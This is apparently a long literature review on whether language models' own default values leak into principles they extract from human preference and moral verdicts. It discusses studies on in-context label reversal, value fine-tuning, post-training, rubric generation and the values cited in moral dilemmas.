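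On new tasks with reversed labels, symbol tuning raised the share of answers that followed the examples by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model. This brought the models back to roughly the level of the original PaLM or slightly above it. On average, they still did not do significantly better than guessing, though they did much better on a few tasks.

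Symbol tuning also helped models infer simple rules from examples, such as removing the last item in a list. The smallest model gained 18.2 points on these tasks and the largest gained 3.6. These tasks are closer to principle extraction, but the models only had to apply the rule to a new list, not state it.

### An override rate that is always zero

A later study of smaller models seems to show that examples cannot override the meaning of a label at all. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. The paper defines this rate as

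$$P\big[\,f(x)=y^{*}\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=\phi(y^{*})\,\big]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, *y*\* is the true label and φ(*y*\*) is the reversed label. The reversed label always differs from the true one, so no answer can equal both. A model would score zero whether it followed the reversed examples perfectly or ignored them, so the rate gives no evidence about whether models can override meanings.

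The paper's other figures show that the model partly followed reversed examples. After eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with 92.5 per cent accuracy. After eight reversed examples, its accuracy fell to 47.4 per cent, and the other 52.6 per cent of its answers matched the reversed labels. An average near 50 per cent could mean that the model was guessing, or that it followed the examples in some prompts and ignored them in others.

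The number of examples also mattered. A single reversed example lowered accuracy on film reviews by only 5 to 10 points, but eight lowered it by more than 40. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* had used 32 examples per prompt for tasks of this kind. Krishna Kumar's results are therefore consistent with a strong prior that weakens gradually with more examples, and they don't show that the prior can't be overcome.

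### Training toward one side of a value

Reversed-label tests examine the meanings of words rather than the values involved in leakage. Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on values using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite ends, or poles, of a cultural value. For example, a traveller can plan every day of a trip or leave the itinerary open, depending on how comfortable they are with uncertainty.

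The questions cover six dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede: comfort with uncertainty, acceptance of unequal authority, individualism versus collectivism, achievement versus care and quality of life, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each pole of each dimension, which made twelve copies of each model. They also trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization and copies of Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then tested the copies on questions left out of training and measured three things:

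- The default score is the share of questions on which a copy picks the trained pole when the prompt asks for neither.
- Steerability is the share on which a copy follows an instruction to answer from a given pole.
- Recognition is the share on which a copy reads a description of a pole and correctly picks the action that expresses it.

A question counts toward steerability or recognition only if the copy answers it correctly for both poles. The table shows averages over the twelve copies of Llama-3.1. The first default score is 50 per cent because half the copies were about to be trained toward each pole.

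| Stage | Default | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before one-sided training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided supervised training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition alone | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27 per cent after 48 of the more than 1,300 updates in a full run. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, two topics left out of the training, so the copies had learned to favour a value in general rather than just memorising answers to particular questions.

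A strong default did not always come with low steerability. Direct preference optimization moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost entirely to the trained pole at every training strength, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent in the weakest setting and fell below 25 per cent in the strongest. A researcher who measures only an extractor's defaults therefore can't tell how hard they will be to change with verdicts.

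In the experiments with human-feedback training, Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the simulated raters agreed. Under the strongest training pressure, the default score reached 92 per cent when the raters were unanimous, 93 per cent when they split 75 to 25, and 70 per cent when they split 55 to 45. The reward formula predicts this sharpening of modest majorities, although the narrowest majority produced a weaker default.

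### Did the models lose the knowledge?

A copy could fail to follow an instruction because it cannot identify the answer the instruction calls for, or because it can identify that answer but gives the other one. Dierking and colleagues found that most failures to follow the instruction occurred on questions where the copy also failed to identify the answer. They take this as evidence that the copies had largely lost the ability to identify which answer expressed the opposing value.

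The repair experiment supports a link between recognition and steerability. The researchers took the copies of Llama-3.1 that had finished one-sided training and trained them only to recognise which action expressed which pole. Steerability recovered along with recognition, and the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, although it fell to 35 per cent in one of the twelve copies. However, the prompts for recognition and steering have similar wording, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the recovery may be transfer between two similar tasks.

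"Lost" may also be too strong a word. A copy guessing at random would get both poles of a question right 25 per cent of the time, so a recognition score of 11 per cent is worse than guessing. The most likely reason is that the copies often picked the same action whichever pole the prompt described. They could do this out of a habit of choosing the favoured action, even if their underlying knowledge were intact.

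Answers in the copies' own words suggest that much of the knowledge survived. The researchers removed the two options and instructed the copies of Llama-3.1 to answer from the pole opposed to their training. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully expressed the requested pole. After the full course of one-sided training, the answers averaged 5.12, so they still leaned toward the requested pole. In multiple choice, the same copies had almost completely stopped following such instructions.

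Recognition and steerability can also move in opposite directions. In a smaller experiment, Dierking and colleagues used political questions from Pew Research Center surveys and trained models toward the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Training on recognition alone then raised both to about 65 per cent. Recognition had started very low, and the one-sided training may have taught the models something about which group holds which view.

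### From recognising a value to naming it

The recognition test closely resembles what the applying model does in ICAI. Poor recognition could therefore lead ICAI to discard a correct principle even after the extractor proposed it.

Suppose one-sided training has made the model that applies the principles always pick the individualist action, regardless of the principle. A rater gives 20 verdicts, all in favour of putting the group first. When the model applies "put the group first", it contradicts all 20 verdicts, so the correct principle gets 20 wrong votes and the filter drops it. "Put the individual first" also gets 20 wrong votes. The finished list would contain neither principle, so it would not show that the rater cared about the group.

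With a rater who always favours the individual, both principles would get 20 correct votes, so the one that is the reverse of what the rater believes would also pass the test.

The extractor works in the other direction, inferring the value behind the chosen answers. A model that cannot tell which answer expresses loyalty to a group may also fail to name loyalty when a rater keeps choosing such answers. A model trained heavily to avoid harm might explain the verdict on Gita, who broke a promise to her dead father, by supposing that somebody was hurt. This is an inference, because Dierking and colleagues tested responses to instructions and did not ask models to infer values from verdicts. There is also reason to doubt it, because an extractor writes in its own words, and free-text performance held up better than multiple-choice performance.

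The experiment also exaggerates what happens to commercial models. Dierking and colleagues trained each copy toward one side of one value to isolate the effect, and they say the set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, whose developers combine many objectives. GPT-4.1 mini was already a released assistant and was highly steerable toward both poles before they trained it, so OpenAI's ordinary post-training had evidently not caused a similar collapse on these six dimensions.

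### Released models and their base versions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary post-training by comparing the released assistant versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with their base versions. They collected more than 90 tasks in which a model must adapt to the examples in its prompt. In many of these tasks, the prompt contains some of one person's answers and the model must predict the next. To be fair to the post-trained models, the researchers tried three prompt formats for each and kept the best result.

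On tasks with a fixed set of answers, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (These counts add up to 75, and the paper does not explain the missing one.) On ordinary tests of ability, where examples mainly bring out knowledge a model already has, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So post-training lowered accuracy mostly on tasks where the examples contained new information, such as one person's opinions.

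One task gave the model up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The last two columns below show the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to the person's real answer, calculated from the average losses that Sorensen and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Probability of real answer, base | Probability of real answer, post-trained |
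|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

Post-training barely changed how often the model's top guess was right. But when their top guess was wrong, the post-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen gave very little probability to the real answer. If the same thing happens with principles, an extractor's top principle could be right fairly often, but the extractor would almost never propose the alternatives.

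Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a particular person would prefer. Developers train assistants for a similar task, and researchers have mostly tested ICAI on similar data. Post-trained extractors may therefore look more responsive to verdicts in those tests than they would be on moral questions.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create priors too strong for examples to override. They also suggest that developers may train too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, or fit their models too closely to particular benchmarks. They leave the choice among these explanations to later work.

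Their own method, spectrum tuning, shows that further training need not make a model less responsive to examples. It trains a base model on sets of examples drawn from many people and sources. On new multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, were more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2.

### OLMo-3, stage by stage

A comparison across the stages of post-training seems to contradict these results. OLMo-3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, one branch produces a general assistant (Instruct) and another produces a model trained to reason through math, coding and science problems (Think).

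In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) attached a small trained component to each copy to push its internal activity toward honesty or dishonesty, and measured whether its yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas changed accordingly. For comparison, Clark simply instructed each copy to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The score runs from 0 to 100. It rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with changes in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions.

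| OLMo-3 copy | Internal component | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Think, direct preference optimization | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 0.0 |

With the internal component, the base model did worst and the final reasoning model did best. But all the scores are very low, and Clark reports that results with this method typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random starting points, about as much as the whole range in that column. The advantage of reasoning training also disappears when the steering comes from an instruction.

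The zeros in the last column have different causes. The base model's answers about honesty did not change. The final reasoning model changed 1.3 per cent of its answers in the intended direction and 8.9 per cent in the wrong one, and a net loss is scored as zero.

Clark's results conflict with those of Sorensen and colleagues mostly because the two studies measured different things. None of Clark's tests involved learning from examples. Clark suggests that the base model failed because it could not follow instructions. But a base model is trained to continue text, so it can pick up a pattern from a person's earlier answers even if it does not understand a request to pretend to be honest. The results of Sorensen and colleagues are more relevant to extraction, because verdicts are examples, and more reliable, because they cover three model families and dozens of tasks.

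Clark's results still point to a practical difficulty, because an extractor has to follow an instruction to write principles as well as learn from verdicts. A base model might respond better to the verdicts but be unable to produce a usable list. The best extractor may therefore be a model partway through post-training. Dierking and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal, Baek and colleagues in which models' use of prompt information that contradicted memorised facts first rose and then fell during instruction tuning. Scores on the OLMo-3 assistant branch follow a similar pattern, peaking after supervised fine-tuning, but they are noisy and so offer only weak support. Since every OLMo-3 copy is public, researchers could run ICAI on the same verdicts with each copy as the extractor and see at which stage the principles depend most on the verdicts.

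## Extracted principles beside the reasons people gave

Some raters write down why they preferred one answer to another. Researchers could check an extracted principle against these reasons as well as the verdicts, but few seem to have done so. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) came close, using HelpSteer2, a public collection of verdicts on chatbot answers that includes the raters' written reasons.

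### The flurk in the glooben

In one HelpSteer2 comparison, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer reply opens with a line about "positive, respectful, and ethical conversations", then names the two nonsense words and asks what they mean. The rater preferred the longer reply.

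The rater objected to the shorter reply's tone, writing that it came across as "a little snarky" and that its request for English seemed dismissive. Bell and colleagues point out that a language model, or a person, could easily conclude instead that the rater wanted more detail.

An extractor could easily make the mistake of writing a principle about style here. An extractor that defaulted to an assistant's usual "be respectful" would have come close to the rater's reason. Bell and colleagues use the case only as an illustration and do not report what an extractor wrote about it.

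### Building principles from reasons

The Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI) method starts from the written reasons in HelpSteer2 and survey answers in PRISM. Before talking to any of the chatbots in the PRISM study, people described the principles they thought AI should follow.

For the written reasons, GPT-4.1-mini reads the user's message, both answers and the rater's reason, and rewrites the reason as a general principle. The grouping and voting then resemble ICAI's, except that GPT-4.1 summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group, where ICAI picks one at random. A principle's score is

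$$\frac{\text{right votes}}{\text{all votes}+9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply, but this rule still favours narrow principles more than ICAI's count of right votes minus wrong ones does. In the earlier example, the broad principle, with 54 right votes out of 90, scores 54/99, or 0.55. The narrow one, with 14 right out of 15, scores 14/24, or 0.58, so it now ranks higher.

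For the survey answers, GPT-4.1 splits each person's statement into separate principles. The algorithm groups these principles so that people with similar values get a share of the groups proportional to their number. It then ranks the groups by how similar the principles in each one are, which Bell and colleagues treat as a rough sign of consensus. This half of the method never tests principles against verdicts. The finished constitution takes five principles from each source.

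People's written reasons limit what the model can plausibly propose, but the model still writes the principles. Its prompt calls for "the large ideas" and rules out specifics, which leaves room for stock phrases. In one printed example, a person wants AI to be friendly and uplifting, to avoid vile or unethical responses, to remember past conversations and always to be respectful. The model's list includes the first three but omits respect. The model may have treated respect as part of friendliness, but the person had listed it separately. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that GCAI is subject to the biases of the model it uses.

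### How people compared the two constitutions

Bell and colleagues also ran ICAI on HelpSteer2, then showed both ten-principle constitutions to 51 people in the United States. One person's answer on coherence is missing from the published counts.

| Question | Preferred GCAI | Preferred ICAI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
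| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

When another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, the large preference for GCAI disappeared. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the ICAI principles and 4.44 for the GCAI ones. The ICAI principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, including moral grounding (3.96 to 3.90). The gaps are within the margin of error except on fairness and resistance to being distorted, although the paper's text reports only one exception.

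Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people noticed what the ICAI list left out. Few people object to "provide helpful, relevant information", so it gets a high rating by itself. But readers have to see the whole list to notice that it has no principle about false or harmful information, preferably beside a list that has one.

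The survey also can't show that written reasons made GCAI's list better, because that list drew on a second dataset. Bell and colleagues searched both datasets for keywords related to six themes:

| Theme | Reasons in HelpSteer2 | Statements in PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
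| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Words about fairness appeared about 16 times as often in the PRISM statements, and words about safety about four times as often. The participants who praised GCAI's concern for safety and fairness were therefore probably responding to principles from PRISM. Bell and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to isolate the effect of reasons, which would leave PRISM out and compare a list built from HelpSteer2 verdicts with one built from the same verdicts plus the reasons.

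Popularity would be a poor measure of leakage, because the participants chose the list they wanted an AI to follow, which may not be the one that best described the HelpSteer2 raters. A list made up entirely of an assistant's default values might have been very popular.

### Mostly style

The ten ICAI principles concern clarity, structure, politeness, relevance and especially detail. Five call for a comprehensive, detailed or elaborated answer. None mentions harm, fairness or truth.

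The lack of principles about harm and fairness is not necessarily an error, since the raters seldom mentioned either in their reasons. The lack of one about accuracy is harder to explain, because a quarter of the written reasons contain a word such as "accurate", "correct" or "evidence". Some of those words must have had other uses, as in "the correct format", but accuracy was still the most common of the six themes. The extractor may have missed it because judging which of two answers is true takes outside knowledge, whereas it can compare their length and organisation from the text alone.

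The GCAI list has principles about accuracy, false or harmful information, impartiality, friendliness and showing intelligence. Bell and colleagues do not mark which dataset each principle came from, but these five read like the survey statements. If they all came from PRISM, the other five, based on raters' reasons, are also mostly about style and usefulness, such as giving step-by-step instructions and matching a requested tone. One of them favours "natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints", while two ICAI principles ask for clear structure. The written reasons may have changed which style the list recommended without increasing its moral content.

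Such an omission can affect a model trained on the list. Bell and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of the ICAI copy's answers and 11 per cent of the GCAI copy's.

Clifford and colleagues' AlpacaEval lists are also mostly about style, and none of the first ten principles mentions harm. The lists are attributed to DeepSeek v3.1 in the captions but to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the text. Some principles are vague, such as a preference for "more specific and professional language". Others are so narrow that they probably came from a single conversation, such as preferences for "more specific hashtags" and for less unnecessary spacing. One, about acknowledging "historical complexity and uncertainty", resembles an assistant's default of giving balanced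 answers.

The narrow principles describe the raters poorly. In the AlpacaEval run with DeepSeek v3.1, half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 training comparisons. At least half were right every time they applied in training. Average accuracy was 88 per cent in training but 59 per cent on unseen comparisons, so many of these principles evidently fitted a few training verdicts by luck. The two PRISM constitutions described earlier had a similar mixture of general and very specific principles.

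The proposals were repetitive as well as narrow. When Clifford and colleagues grouped them by meaning, a single cluster dominated. The extractor may have reused one stock contrast and changed only what it applied to, since three of the first ten principles in the printed list call for something "specific" (language, examples of benefits, and hashtags).

ICAI+, a refined version of ICAI, discards weak principles early and has the model rewrite middling ones after seeing cases where they succeeded and failed. Its proposals were more varied than ordinary ICAI's, and at least four of the first ten in the printed list mention accuracy or correctness, compared with none of ordinary ICAI's first ten. The rewriting may have uncovered something the raters cared about, or the model may have added a value of its own while rewording the principles. AlpacaEval doesn't include written reasons for its verdicts,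 so nobody can check which happened.

On ordinary chatbot data, extracted lists seem to drift toward style and clarity more than toward avoiding harm or seeking balance. This may not carry over to moral verdicts. A rater who condemns Farid for revealing a colleague's illness is judging an act rather than a piece of writing, so "choose the clearer answer" can't explain the verdict. The extractor would need another explanation, and these lists are little help in predicting what it would be.

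### Criteria written by people and by models

Another way to compare human reasons with a model's is to have both write criteria for the same task. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers. Experts read only the user's instruction and wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks that a good answer should pass. Language models wrote their own checks from the same instruction. A model then used one set or the other to choose between the two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with human verdicts.

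| Model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the models' own criteria. The scores in the first two columns are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

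The criteria also differed in content. Five methods for generating criteria recovered 26 to 54 per cent of those the experts had written, and 54 to 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had supplied.

In one example, a user asked for code that converts every database query from one language to another. The experts wanted an admission that this was unrealistic, but the model's criteria required a software library the user had never mentioned. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the user to be asked for the rate, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed one.

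The largest gap was on safety. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly in 33.8 per cent of the safety pairs with no criteria, 31.3 per cent with its own criteria and 95.0 per cent with human ones. The human criteria stated when an answer should refuse, which the models often failed to propose. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but the result suggests that a model trained to avoid harm does not always write "avoid harm" when it names a standard. The models may have proposed criteria about helpfully completing the task instead of criteria about refusing it.

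Generating more criteria did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0 per cent with four sampled sets of criteria and 46.8 per cent with 32. Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57 per cent however many sets it sampled, but reached 75.4 per cent with two randomly chosen human criteria. This fits the earlier calculation about principles that nobody proposes.

This experiment measures something close to a model's prior, because the models wrote their criteria without seeing any verdicts or even the answers. It can't show how much seeing verdicts would have corrected those criteria. People other than the raters wrote the human criteria afterwards, and a senior reviewer removed anything subjective or disputed, so those criteria aren't the raters' own reasons either.

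When a model labels values in its own conversations, its defaults can affect both the conversations and the labels. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study at the AI company Anthropic, used this design. A high count for helpfulness could then come from the model's behaviour, its labelling, or both. Having people label a sample of the same conversations would help separate the two.

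### A crowd's criteria, condensed by a model

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and also rate criteria for judging them. Each participant saw up to 20 questions about contested topics, such as whether universal basic income would help the American economy. For each question, they ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria.

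Hitzig and colleagues note that many explanations would be plausible from the rankings alone, including length, nuance, specificity and confidence. Much the same explanations fill the ICAI lists. The participants' criteria were often more definite and sometimes conflicted. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

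A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per question. A language model helped to merge and select them, and people reviewed the results. One question comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants favoured an answer that would "state a clear moral objection" to the discrimination, and they also favoured a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short version includes neither criterion. Its criteria are that the chatbot should warn about legal risks, challenge stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage advertisements aimed only at men. The moral objection may have been left out because it was rated lower than these, or because it conflicted with the neutral tone.

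Condensing the criteria barely changed how well they predicted the crowd's order. In a follow-up with new answers to 140 of the questions, the full criteria matched that order for 75 per cent of pairs of answers, and the short version matched it for 76 per cent. A summary can evidently omit an explicit moral reason without a measurable loss of accuracy on such a test.

### Are stated reasons the real ones?

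People's stated reasons are an imperfect standard, because a rater may choose an answer on a quick impression and then look for a respectable justification. In the flurk example, the rater also said the longer reply was more open to "creative or playful engagement". This is hard to believe, because that reply begins with a formal statement about ethical conversations. The rater may have come up with at least part of this reason after choosing.

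The way researchers collect reasons can also shape them. Bell and colleagues print one HelpSteer2 reason arranged under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which look more like form fields than a person's own thoughts. Hitzig and colleagues warn that their ready-made criteria may have anchored participants' answers, and that people differ in how well they can say what they want and how much effort they put into saying it.

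These doubts affect how to interpret the lack of an accuracy principle in the ICAI list. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. If the HelpSteer2 raters did the same while writing that they cared about accuracy, the ICAI list could describe their choices better than the reasons they gave. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the extracted principle or the stated reason is wrong.

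One check is whether stated reasons predict later choices. In the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The figure was similar for people who had helped write the criteria and for newcomers. Because people disagree, no single score could have matched everyone's preferences. The scores also pooled all the participants' criteria, so they don't show how well a person's reasons predict their own choices.

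Moral verdicts would raise the same difficulty. A rater might condemn all six broken promises and explain each time that somebody got hurt, just because people usually say that about wrong acts. An extractor that read these reasons would report "avoid harm", and the phrase would come from the rater rather than from the model's training. If the rater also condemned Gita, whose broken promise hurt nobody, that verdict would be evidence against the rater's explanation for the other six.

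## Values that models and people cite in moral dilemmas

A leaked principle about style would stand out in a list extracted from verdicts on human conduct, but moral defaults such as care or fairness would be harder to notice. To detect such leaks, it helps to know which moral values models cite when none are suggested, and how often people cite the same ones.

Most research on the values cited in moral dilemmas compares a model's reasons for its own verdicts with people's reasons for theirs. This comparison measures something close to the model's default values, but it doesn't show what happens when a model reads other people's verdicts.

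### Ten values on a Reddit forum

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. The collection has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, each with a written reason. Models have read much of this forum in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and kept only the 7.2 per cent that the same model never recognised as coming from the forum.

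Ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, then judged the same dilemmas. Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had, and gave a short reason each time. A language-model tool called Value Kaleidoscope picked out the values mentioned in each reason, and the researchers grouped the 3,783 different phrases it produced into 60 values.

The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions. People's ten most common made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values were on both lists:

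| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% | 4.1 |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% | 3.3 |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% | 5.0 |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 |

Most of the overuse comes from autonomy, care and well-being, which together account for 46 per cent of the models' mentions and 12 per cent of people's. An extractor that overused the same values probably wouldn't cite autonomy to explain the six broken promises, since respect for people's own choices would tend to excuse the promisers, but care and well-being fit all six stories. Promise-keeping is not among the 60 values, so the study can't show whether models cite it less than people do.

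It is less clear which values the models neglected. Russo and colleagues report that people cited inclusivity 41 per cent more often than models did, the largest gap on their list, followed by convenience at 19 per cent. These gaps are too small to fit the other figures. The 50 values outside the models' top ten made up 18.4 per cent of the models' mentions and about 65 per cent of people's, so people cited them 3.5 times as often on average, and at least one of them must have a gap that large.

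The contrast also depends on comparing a model with a crowd, since 32 strangers will give more varied reasons than one model answering 32 times. The models were also instructed to be concise. The gap was smaller within single dilemmas, where people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how evenly mentions were spread over different values.

Models can list many moral considerations when asked. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), models identified most of the considerations that a person had listed for a case and added many more. Across 100 cases and 11 models, the researchers counted 5,748 considerations listed only by the model and 2,542 listed only by the person. The models' additions leaned heavily toward practical wisdom (2,559, against 542 from people) and toward uncertainty and the limits of one's own perspective (829 against 285). People more often supplied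 general duties and consequences specific to the case. A model with that leaning could well include "keep promises" in a long list of considerations but omit it from a constitution limited to five principles.

### A tool that may share the bias

Value Kaleidoscope is a language model, so its own defaults may have affected which values it found. GPT-4o-mini also named the groups, although five people then checked and corrected them. Value Kaleidoscope might label a blunt comment such as "your house, your rules" as "autonomy", which would make people look more like models than they are. It might also misclassify slang and spread people's comments across many values, which would make people look more varied than they are. Russo and colleagues note that earlier researchers validated the tool extensively against human labels, but it could still be less accurate on Reddit comments than on a model's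 tidy explanations.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) avoids part of this problem because people and models both selected their moral grounds from set options. The leading models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people, especially on moral principles. The overlap between people's and models' selections was lowest for principles of deontology, the ethics of duties such as keeping promises, at 0.235 (1 would normally mean identical selections). People and models often chose different grounds for the same final verdict, the kind of error that reconstruction accuracy cannot detect.

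*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models could match people's moral judgments of a whistleblower while attributing different motives to the whistleblower than people did.

### Agreement on split cases

Russo and colleagues also compared verdicts. For each dilemma, they measured the difference between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. The GPT models were off by about 25 percentage points on average, and pooling the answers of all ten models reduced this to 22. The models did well where people nearly all agreed, but where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models were off by 34 points and the pool by about 30. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave one answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

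Much of this decline would appear with any decisive judge, whatever its values. A model that always gave the majority verdict, for example, would be off by about 5 points where 90 to 100 per cent of people agree, and by about 45 points where only 50 to 60 per cent do.

The lean toward "acceptable" could be a real default, but it does not appear everywhere. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that every model tested except Qwen3-235B blamed the person telling the story more than human judges did. Models may have no general tendency to excuse or condemn, and their lean may depend on the prompt or the answer scale.

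Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling to narrow the gap. It first counts how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons. For each topic, such as family or work, it draws a set of value frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions that stay near a chosen average. For each human verdict on a dilemma, it then uses these frequencies to draw a profile, such as three values with a weight for each, and the model must judge the dilemma by that profile. Repeating this with many profiles imitates a group of people who care about different things.

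The average difference from people's verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3 per cent improvement. The top ten values' share of the models' mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, described below, brought no improvement, so the detail in the 60 values seems to have mattered.

The most striking result is on dilemmas with little agreement, where the difference fell from 31 points to 5. Much of that gain could come simply from random profiles making a model's answers more varied, because a model whose answers split evenly would be off by only about 5 points where 50 to 60 per cent of people agree. More varied answers can't explain the overall result, because an even split would be off by about 45 points on nearly unanimous cases.

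Dynamic Moral Profiling shows that models can use values they seldom cite unprompted. Its profiles come from people's written reasons, so it isn't evidence that models can infer those values from verdicts.

### Harm and fairness under many personas

If a model's moral defaults changed easily with its prompt, an extractor might avoid applying them when reading someone else's verdicts. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) tested how much these defaults change when models play characters. The seven models were Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

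Each of the seven models answered two psychological questionnaires as 200 invented people, who differed in age, sex, religion, occupation, country and other details. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. About 90 per cent of the answers on harm and fairness fell on the same two neighbouring options out of six, compared with 62 to 68 per cent for the other three concerns. Answers on harm and fairness varied least in all seven models, and two further sets of 200 invented people gave almost identical results.

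The models did respond to some details. On the other questionnaire, scores for tradition rose from 2.48 for characters without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Lee and colleagues caution that this difference may partly reflect stereotyping.

Stable answers about harm needn't be a fault. One item is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do, and most people would probably agree whatever their religion or job. The stability measures include no human answers, so they can't show whether real people's answers would have varied more.

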